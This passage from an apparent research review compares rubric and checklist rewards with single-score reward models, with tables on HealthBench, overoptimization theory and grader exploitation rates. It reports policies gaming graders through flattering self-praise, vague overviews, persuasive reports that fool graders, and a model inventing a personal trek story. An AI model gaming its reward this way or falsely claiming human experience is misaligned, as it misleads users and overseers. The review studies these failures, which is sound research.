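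*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that judging each criterion in a separate call is a common precaution against halo effects. This prevents one verdict from influencing the next, but the same grader still reads the same text each time. Using different models for different rules could help more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of five graders preferred answers padded with filler, one preferred shorter answers, and one was nearly neutral. The weak transfer of Adv-RM's attacks also suggests that using different models could help. Different graders can still share errors, however. The title of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes its cheaper judges as "wrong in the same places" as language models.

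A written rubric also gives an attacker a new target. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a language model reads a rubric and tries to write the highest-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is honest. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a separate verifier judges whether a high-scoring answer is genuine without seeing its score. These attacks can exploit missing rules as well as grader errors.

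### The same attack on joint and separate judgments

*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares a grader that judges all the criteria in one call with the same grader judging smaller groups of criteria in separate calls, which the paper calls sharding. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 judged an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. Its agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.79 with separate calls and 0.60 with one call. Giving the single call the same total computing budget as the separate calls did not help.

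To attack the grader, Akinwande and colleagues left the work itself unchanged and had a language model write eight reports arguing that it met every criterion, then kept the report that gained the most acceptances. On one submission, this raised the share of unmet criteria accepted by a single call grading all the criteria from 8 to 30 percent, while separate calls accepted only 4 percent. The researchers conclude that an overloaded grader leaves some criteria unchecked and relies on the report for those. Grading the criteria in smaller groups removes that weakness. In one test, grading 32 criteria per call agreed with experts better than grading one per call.

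Splitting the grading into separate calls gave much less protection when the attacker argued persuasively for each criterion. On legal documents, persuasion raised the single call's wrongful acceptance rate from 33 to 51 percent, and separate calls lowered it only to 40 percent. An attacker that could revise its argument over five rounds eventually got 55 percent of the unmet criteria accepted with separate calls and 52 percent with one call. Adding a second model to argue the opposite side reduced acceptance to 39 percent, but the grader then rejected about a quarter or more of the criteria the work did meet.

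Both of these graders give a verdict on every criterion, so neither is a single-score reward model. No published experiment seems to have tested a rule-level grader and a single-score model against the same attack. The percentages in existing work are not comparable, because Bukharin and colleagues counted wrongly ranked pairs, Zhao and colleagues counted empty answers that graders accepted, and Akinwande and colleagues counted unmet criteria. A direct test would need the usual controls and would have to give an attacker the same number of attempts against each reward.

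## 2025: prompt-specific rubrics compared with single-score rewards

In 2025, while some researchers were attacking graders, others trained policies against a newer kind of rule-specific reward, in which each prompt has its own rubric. Sparrow's 23 rules and OpenAI's 21 propositions were fixed lists. Fixed lists suit safety, where the same harms recur, but the criteria for a good ordinary answer depend on the question. General rules don't include the right dose of a particular drug or the third condition in a user's request.

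In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on four general criteria, which asked for answers that were correct, complete, concise and useful, and others on criteria specific to each prompt. The policy trained on general criteria did worse. They concluded that such criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the errors that are common in answers to it.

### Who writes the criteria

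A team can write 23 rules by hand but not a separate rubric for each of 20,000 prompts, so developers usually have a language model write the rubrics. Whether a rubric omits something important then depends on that model.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI gave the model a reference answer to each question and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They produced rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric.

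Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had no reference answers. They used small models to generate answers of varying quality, then prompted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to list the ways an answer could fail. On 50 instructions that they checked by hand, these checklists covered more of what mattered than checklists based on the instruction alone. On 500 instructions, GPT-4o rated the new checklists slightly lower on coverage but better overall.

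In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the model that writes the rubrics. They fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on 20,000 to 30,000 rubrics written by human experts, then compared its criteria with the experts' on new prompts. The F1 score for the match rose from 0.64 to 0.79. If precision and recall were equal, the model would still miss about a fifth of the experts' criteria.

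### Explicit and implicit scoring

Gunjal and colleagues turned a rubric into a reward in two ways. In explicit scoring, the usual method, the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A pitfall counts as met when the answer avoids it.

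One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, one for the formula and one for the correct dose of about 150 milliequivalents. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends twice the correct dose but meets the other six criteria scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

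With implicit scoring, the grader reads the whole rubric at once and rates the answer from 1 to 10. It can give an answer a low rating for recommending a dangerous dose, no matter what else the answer gets right. But the rating does not show which criteria the answer missed, and the weight of each criterion is not fixed. Implicit scoring is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of reward, because it uses specific criteria but makes a single overall judgment.

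Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which contains medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit scoring did best overall. The researchers think fixed weights are hard to tune and can be brittle. They did not test which method is easier to game, but other researchers studied that question in 2026.

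In the main baseline, the same grader rated answers directly from 1 to 10 without any criteria. Implicit scoring beat this baseline by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms.

### How much the criteria add

Unlike the direct rating, the rubrics included information from the reference answers. A second experiment helps separate the effect of that information from the effect of using rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, varying what the grader saw besides the prompt and the answer.

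| What the grader also saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Access to the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one. Turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. Rubrics made without reference answers did about as well as reference answers alone. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference rating, but a lead of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support that.

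A rubric can also bring in knowledge from a stronger model that writes it. This seems to explain little of the gain, because a policy scored 31.9 percent when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and only 34.2 percent with GPT-4o, whose rubrics produced the highest score in that test.

The grader also matters, so the researchers repeated the comparison with four graders, this time training on their own medical dataset. For each grader, they trained one policy with rubrics and one with direct ratings.

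| Grader | With rubric | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

Rubrics helped with every grader, by 2 points on average. The gain was largest for the smallest grader and negligible for the 14B model. A weak grader can often detect whether an answer mentions a particular test, even if it can't identify what a good medical answer should contain.

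All these comparisons used implicit scoring, so they show the benefit of telling the grader what to look for, but not whether scoring the criteria separately adds anything. The importance labels did not help in another test, where rubrics without them gave a score of 38.8 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for complete rubrics and 34.9 percent for rubrics with only the essential criteria.

HealthBench may also favor rubric-trained policies, since it scores answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the main experiment's answers in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit the grader's errors in training could also have scored higher on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is less likely to come from such exploitation, because the policy has to pick the correct option.

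### Checklists and trained reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues scored each checklist item separately and compared the result with trained reward models. For each item, they averaged 25 scores between 0 and 100 from the 72B Qwen model. If a short program could check the item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. The answer's overall score was a weighted average of its item scores.

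They sampled two answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the scores to decide which was better. They kept the 40 percent of pairs whose scores differed most on some item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs without scoring new answers during training. The baselines used the same process but chose the better answer in other ways.

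The first three columns below measure how well policies follow explicit instructions. FollowBench counts an answer only if it meets every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are win rates on general requests, adjusted for style and length respectively.

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
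| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

(The figure of 72.6 for the four fixed qualities may be an error, because the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1.)

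The checklist policy was the only one to improve on all five tests, and it led on the three about explicit instructions. Skywork did better on both tests of general requests. The title's claim therefore holds for instructions that users can break into requirements, but not for overall quality. InFoBench and FollowBench also score answers against lists of requirements, much as the checklists do.

The comparison with Skywork changes several things, including the size of the judge and the data behind it. The 72B judge with one overall score is a better control because it uses the same model as the checklist method and also averages 25 scores. Adding the checklist raised the results on all five tests by 3.4 to 8.0 points. Some of that gain came from the programs, since the FollowBench score without them was 73.8, which kept about 3.5 points of the 5-point gain on that test. The checklist also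 used more computation because it needed 25 scores for every item instead of 25 for the whole answer.

One example suggests why the questions helped. When the prompt was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. When it scored the checklist items, the correct translation received 95.2 and the garbled text 0. The program for the same checklist passed both.

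The row with four fixed qualities shows the effect of fitting the criteria to the prompt. The judge separately rated instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. This version did about as well as the checklist on general requests and clearly worse on IFEval and InFoBench. Separate scores for broad qualities may be enough when a request has no special conditions. However, the four ratings also used a different scale, which ran only from 1 to 5.

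On RewardBench, the checklist was less accurate than Skywork, with 88.5 percent on reasoning and 71.4 percent on safety compared with Skywork's 98.1 and 93.0 percent. Training with the checklist still produced a policy that followed instructions better.

None of this shows which reward withstands more optimization, because the checklist scored only answers from the starting model, not those the policy learned to write.

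### Rules added to a learned reward

AutoRule, which draws its rules from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about preferences, did involve continued optimization. Wang and Xiong calculated its hybrid reward as follows:

total reward = reward model score + 10 × (s₁ + … + s_K)/K − 7.5 − KL penalty

The fraction is the mean of K yes-or-no verdicts, one for each rule. The numbers 10 and 7.5 bring the rule term to roughly the same scale as the learned score. An answer that meets an extra fifth of the rules gains 2 points, whichever rules they are.

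Unlike the rubrics above, the rules are the same for every prompt. Wang and Xiong took them from 256 preference examples, then merged them, which reduced the list to 1 to 2 percent of its original length.

In the two-pass run, the policy with rules outlasted two of the three without them. A bigger grader can't explain this, because the grader was no larger than the reward model. The rules also came from the same preference dataset as the reward model. But DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, wrote the rules, so its knowledge may have helped. A reward model trained on DeepSeek-R1's preferences would have been a fairer baseline.

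The advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0 disappeared in reduced versions of the method, as it did on UltraFeedback. The full method won 21.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 after adjustment for length, and the best baseline won 16.8 percent. Two reduced versions, which dropped the grader's requirement for concise answers, the rescaling of the rule term, or both, won 14.5 and 16.5 percent.

The grader's verdicts were also less certain than their yes-or-no form suggests. When Wang and Xiong sampled the verdict on the same answer and rule 100 times, about 84 percent of the samples matched the majority. During training they always used the most likely verdict. This makes the reward repeatable, but a policy can still be rewarded when a mistaken yes is only slightly more likely than a no.

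### Rubrics for mathematical reasoning

In mathematics, developers often give a reward of 1 for the correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion. A grader rarely misjudges whether the final answer is correct, but the criterion doesn't cover the reasoning, so a policy can earn the full reward for a flawed solution.

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied "Miracle Steps", where the correct result suddenly appears in a solution after several invalid steps. Memorization is one likely cause. When the model had to answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83 percent of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

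The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem and score sample solutions against it from 0 to 10. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to predict those scores. As in implicit scoring, the model takes the whole rubric as input and outputs one number. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 9,000 problems for 200 steps, one with the rubric reward and one with the final-answer reward. They counted the faults in solutions that reached the correct answer.

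| Fault | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked condition, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71 percent. Harmless errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. They also sampled 1,024 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. The share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent.

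Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores, and also judged which solutions were sound, so its judgments could have favored the rubric-trained policy. Human checks reduce this concern, since they agreed well with Gemini's judgments (an F1 score of 0.90) and found no bias toward that policy.

The baseline here ignores the reasoning completely and is not a preference score, so the result shows the value of judging the reasoning at all. A single-score reward model that read the full solution might also have reduced Miracle Steps.

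The experiment also does not separate the effect of the rubrics from Gemini's ability, as Yuan, Mang and colleagues acknowledge. They say a control without rubrics would have been too expensive because Gemini would have had to score every step, with about 200 calls per problem. But Gemini had already scored whole solutions against the rubrics. A much cheaper test would have been to have it score the same solutions without rubrics and train a second reward model on those scores.

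The rubric reward model also made mistakes on the solutions that training reinforces most. Of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6 percent reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

### Early signs of gaming

Reward gaming occurred even in the checklist experiment, where optimization was limited. In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies sometimes wrote a general overview instead of the answer the user wanted. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing the task. They added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, for whether the answer addressed the request directly, left out unnecessary material and suited the context. Because the reward is a weighted average, this lowers the reward for overviews but doesn't rule them out.

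At Meta, He and colleagues likewise list the exploitation of particular criteria as a main difficulty in training with rubrics, and they also added criteria to prevent it. To train a better grader, they collected human verdicts on individual criteria, with reasons, and used about 5,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 14,000 for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplied the annotators, reports that the grader's agreement with people reached an F1 score of 0.728, 41 percent higher than a prompted model's.

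The full method improved Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on the researchers' own benchmark, where an answer passes only if it meets all its criteria. This gain is measured against the model before training, not against a policy trained with a single-score reward. Tens of thousands of expert annotations and the improved grader also contributed to the gain, so it is weak evidence about the effect of decomposition.

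*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of reward gaming from that year. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing and emotional conversation, using a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first training runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit individual criteria, and its reward jumped without any real improvement in its answers. The researchers looked for recurring tricks in the answers with unusually high rewards.

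They built a filter against two of them: opening with praise for the user's question, as in "This is a great question," and praising the answer itself, for example in a closing note that calls it comprehensive and well structured. An answer that does either gets a reward of zero, whatever its other scores.

Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures for runs with and without it. The filter covers only tricks that the researchers had already seen. It also looks for praise of the question only in the first sentence, so a policy could move the compliment to the second.

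They also trained policies on one type of rubric at a time. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two tests of instruction following, and one trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Because each policy partly lost an ability that its rubrics left out, the researchers trained in stages, beginning with instruction following.

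One of their examples shows a missing rule that the filter would not catch. A style rubric required a natural voice, concrete details and no "AI-speak". The models were asked when in their lives they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it had no personal experiences, while the trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The researchers present this as a success in controlling style, and by the rubric's criteria it may be, but no criterion covered whether the story was true. Sparrow's fixed list had included a rule against pretending to be a person.

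## 2025: why errors among the best-scoring answers matter most

The rubric experiments of 2025 mostly compared policies after a fixed amount of training. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that as training continues, reward errors among the highest-scoring answers, the "tail" of the title, do far more damage than errors elsewhere. They developed a way of writing rubrics that reduces those errors, and measured how long policies could train before their answers got worse.

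### How optimization magnifies errors at the top

Suppose training finds the best possible policy for a reward with a KL penalty of strength λ. That policy has a simple form:

π(a|q) ∝ π₀(a|q) · exp(score(q, a)/λ)

The policy weights each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 times as large for a top-scoring answer as for a bottom-scoring one. The policy therefore writes mostly answers that the proxy scores highly, and the proxy's mistakes about poor answers hardly affect it.

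To turn this into a theorem, Zhang and colleagues made three assumptions:

- The proxy score depends only on an answer's true quality, so equally good answers get equal scores.
- True quality is uniform between 0 and 1 for the original model's answers. An answer of quality 0.9 is then better than 90 percent of them.
- Proxy scores are also uniform between 0 and 1, so the proxy can put answers in the wrong order but cannot bunch them together.

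Let g(u) be the true quality of answers with proxy score u. The trained policy's chance of beating the original model is then

win rate = ∫₀¹ g(u) e^{u/λ} du / [λ(e^{1/λ} − 1)]

The KL divergence depends only on λ, so any two proxies that meet the assumptions move the policy equally far at the same λ. Any difference in their win rates then comes only from g.

As an example, take one proxy that ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order and the better half correctly, and another that does the opposite. Both misorder a random pair only when the two answers fall in the reversed half, so both are 75 percent accurate. The formula gives these win rates:

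| KL (nats) | Perfect reward | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers the win rate by at most about 0.02, and the loss disappears as optimization continues. When the better half is reversed, the win rate peaks at about 0.63 and then falls toward 0.50, a pattern similar to the curves of Gao and colleagues. It falls because this proxy gives its highest score to an answer of average quality.

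Zhang and colleagues plotted several patterns of ranking errors. A proxy that ranked only the best 10 percent of answers correctly performed nearly as well as a perfect reward at moderate KL divergence. When the best 40 percent were in the right order, even the worst ordering of the rest did little harm.

Real rewards break two of the theorem's assumptions. A reward model that favors longer answers gives different scores to equally good answers, which the first assumption rules out. A short rubric produces many ties, which the third rules out. The theorem explains why errors among the best-scoring answers matter, but it cannot predict when a particular rubric will fail.

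### Why excellent answers are hard to learn from

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to rank them correctly, but the policy rarely produces any. Finding two answers from the policy's best 1 percent takes about 200 samples per prompt on average, or a million for 5,000 prompts, and someone must then pick out the best answers from those samples.

A stronger model can easily supply good answers, but they differ from the policy's answers in more than quality. A single-score model learns from the whole text, so it may reward any feature that happens to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. For instance, if the better answers tend to have a summary table, the reward model may learn to score tables highly. The policy can then earn reward by adding tables to poor answers.

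A rubric's specific criteria should be less prone to this, but two strong answers often meet all the obvious ones and get the same score.

### Refining a rubric by comparing strong answers

Zhang and colleagues therefore revise each rubric until it separates strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3. The method then repeats these steps:

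1. Score a pool of candidate answers from stronger models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Show GPT-4.1 both answers and the rubric, and have it add, rewrite, split or delete criteria so that the rubric distinguishes them better.

As the criteria improve, weaker answers fall in the ranking, so each round compares stronger candidates. The instructions to GPT-4.1 do not specify which of the two answers is better, so the new criteria depend on the model's judgment of which differences matter.

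One medical prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria for stating that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that other nerves may be affected. The grader gave only the first answer credit for these, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

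The researchers also compared rubric revisions based on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with those based on answers from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The stronger model's answers more often led GPT-4.1 to split a complex criterion into parts, while the weaker model's answers more often led it to correct mistakes in the rubric. Most of these differences were small.

### The training experiments

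The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others the policy wrote for the same prompt. They used two sets of general prompts and one set of medical prompts. Each set had 5,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. During training, GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers against the criteria.

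GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. With the unrefined rubrics, the policy's win rates on the two general sets were 31.3 and 29.7 percent. Four rounds of refinement, using candidate answers from 16 frontier models, raised them to 39.7 and 35.1 percent.

For the medical prompts, the researchers also trained single-score reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the reward models learned from those choices. The pairs came from the policy's starting model, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both.

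| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 17.2% |
| Single score, starting model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Single score, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Single score, both | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Unrefined rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined, 1 pair from Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined, 1 pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined, 4 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5% |
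| Refined, 4 pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Adding Gemini's answers to the starting model's answers raised the single-score policy's win rate but not its HealthBench score. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward model learned superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. That is plausible, but they did not examine which features it learned.

They then trained policies for longer on the medical prompts to see when quality would fall. With the unrefined rubric, or one refined on a single pair, the win rate peaked early and dropped quickly after about 60 steps. With repeated refinement on varied answers, the decline began only after about 160 steps. The training reward rose similarly in all these runs, so it did not indicate when quality would fall.

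Refinement thus delayed overoptimization by about 100 steps. The long runs did not include a single-score reward, so they cannot show whether either kind of rubric delays overoptimization longer than a single score does. The delay is also measured in training steps, so a policy that changes more slowly could take longer to overoptimize even if its reward were no better.

### Did accuracy at the top improve?

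The theory predicts that refinement works by improving accuracy among the best answers. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. They used pairs of stronger answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weaker answers from the untrained policy.

| Rubric | Stronger answers | Weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 40.3% | 66.2% |
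| 1 pair from Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 pairs from 16 models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Agreement rose about twice as much on the stronger answers, as predicted. However, the researchers counted every tie as an error, so these figures don't separate wrong rankings from ties. Refinement may mainly have broken ties rather than corrected wrong rankings. That would help training for a different reason, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the policy's answers get the same reward.

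The stronger pairs were also ordinary answers from a better model, which is a looser test than using the top few percent of answers, as in the theorem. The rubric that trained the best policy did slightly worse on these pairs than the rubric refined only with Gemini's answers, though the gap is within the margin of error.

### Rubrics or refinement?

Splitting the judgment into criteria was not enough to beat a single score. The simplest test is the unrefined rubric, which had separate criteria and the same author and grader as the refined ones. The policy trained with it had a win rate 5 points lower than the policy trained with a single-score model on the starting model's answers. With 1,000 test prompts, that gap is more than twice its standard error. The two policies scored nearly the same on HealthBench.

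The improvement came from refining the rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote both the original and revised versions, so the improvement was not due to a stronger author. It could still be due to stronger example answers, because the pool included answers from GPT-5 and o3, and a revised rubric can include medical knowledge from those answers that GPT-4.1 would not have added unprompted.

Rubrics seem to make better use of such answers. When both methods had one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt, the rubric policy won 26.5 percent of comparisons and the single-score policy 22.4 percent. On HealthBench the scores were 31.6 and 28.0 percent. This is the closest match in the experiment, but the rubric method still used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, while the single-score method used a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A better control would have given GPT-4.1-mini the same two answers as examples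 and had it rate the policy's answers with one overall score.

The best refined rubric also drew on 16 answers per prompt, while the single-score models used only two or four. It led the best single-score policy by 3.7 points, a little under twice the standard error. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have successfully trained single-score models on answers from other models, using up to 20 million samples. Their result therefore applies mainly to fields such as medicine, where data on that scale is hard to find.

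In these experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labeled the preference pairs and judged the final answers. The researchers used one model for all three tasks so that disagreement between models would not obscure the effect of the example answers. This also means that both kinds of reward came from the same model that judged the answers. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the best refined rubric also led there.

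### Tests in 2026

Two later projects used the method as a baseline and found that it worked with other rubric writers. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Refinement raised their average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 71.1 to 76.0 percent across nine test sets. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and reported a rise from 70.1 to 74.0 percent.

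Both projects also trained three small Qwen policies and evaluated each on five measures. In both projects, every policy scored higher on every measure when trained with refined rubrics than with unrefined ones. For one policy, Qwen2.5-7B, much of the benefit came from longer answers. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 10.9 points in *Rubrics on Trial* and 7.1 in *RubricArmor*, but 3.9 and 1.7 points after adjustment for length. Zhang and colleagues had told their judge to ignore length but did not adjust their win rates for it. Neither project included a single-score reward or measured when overoptimization began.

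*RubricArmor* also criticizes the method for refining rubrics with whatever good answers are available rather than with answers written to exploit the rubric. The theorem supports this objection because its exponential factor depends on the proxy score, not on true quality. A bad answer that fools the grader therefore gets as much weight as an excellent one with the same score, and comparing two excellent answers may never reveal the bad one. Mahmoud and colleagues had already found in May 2026 that policies trained on rubrics can write worse answers overall even when a strong grader applies the criteria correctly.

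Other researchers examined the theory itself using best-of-n sampling. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, dropped the assumption that equally good answers get equal scores. They replaced g(u) with Q(u), the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score:

expected quality of the best of n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^{n−1} du

At n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1 percent of scores. Quality can decline as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease that begins within the top 1 percent has little effect until n approaches 100.

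Some errors among the top-scoring answers do no such harm. Independent, normally distributed noise, for example, only slows the rise in quality. If the noise produces extreme values more often, the highest scores eventually have almost no relation to quality, and the selected answers become no better than random ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes another failure, in which wrong answers score lower on average but their scores vary more. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about exp(1²/(2 × 0.3²)), or 260 samples.

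Gui and colleagues then looked for such failures in 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures among the top-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. A measure based on the four highest-scoring answers predicted where limiting n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. These tests covered only about 2.5 nats of optimization, so they could not detect errors confined to the very highest scores, which a long reinforcement learning run might reach.

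## May to June 2026: policies exploit grader errors, and rule-level scores show where

In the long training runs of Zhang and colleagues, answers got worse while the reward kept rising, but win rates could not show which criteria the policy had learned to appear to meet. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tracked verdicts on individual criteria during training. They found that when a policy was trained with a weak grader, the grader's mistakes accounted for a growing share of the new credit the policy received.

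### One grader for training, three for checking

The researchers used GRPO to train four policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one policy for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). The prompts came from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated rubrics. All other settings were the same across runs, including a KL penalty of 0.01.

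A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the policies' answers to 300 evaluation prompts at checkpoints throughout training, using the same rubrics and instructions as the training grader. Because the three models come from different developers, a trick learned against the training grader is less likely to work on all of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had judged about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that both verdicts count equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, scored 80 in both. The panel therefore judges better than the weak grader but not measurably better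 than the strong one, so it may be wrong when it rejects credit that the strong grader gave.

### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the grader starts to mark criteria as met that it had marked as unmet before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

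For example, if the grader newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight and all three panel models reject 130 of them, the exploitation rate is 130/200, or 65 percent. A criterion that only two panel models reject does not count, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

The table shows the results next to each grader's error rate on answers from the untrained policy.

| Subject and grader | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
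|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science, weak grader | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The two columns have different denominators. If a grader credits 35 of 100 criteria and 10 of those credits are wrong, it has wrongly credited 10 percent of all criteria but 29 percent of the ones it credited. The error rate should be even higher among new credits, because the grader's verdict on a borderline criterion can change when the answer has hardly changed. The 39 percent rate at the first checkpoint is therefore not evidence that the policy had already learned to exploit the grader, but the increase to 65 percent is better evidence of exploitation.

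Part of that increase could have a harmless cause, because verdicts that flip by chance make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. But chance flips would not lower the panel's scores, which did fall in medicine with the weak grader. The panel's average score there rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training reward peaked at the end of the run. In science, the panel's score was nearly flat after step 250, so the evidence for a real decline is weaker.

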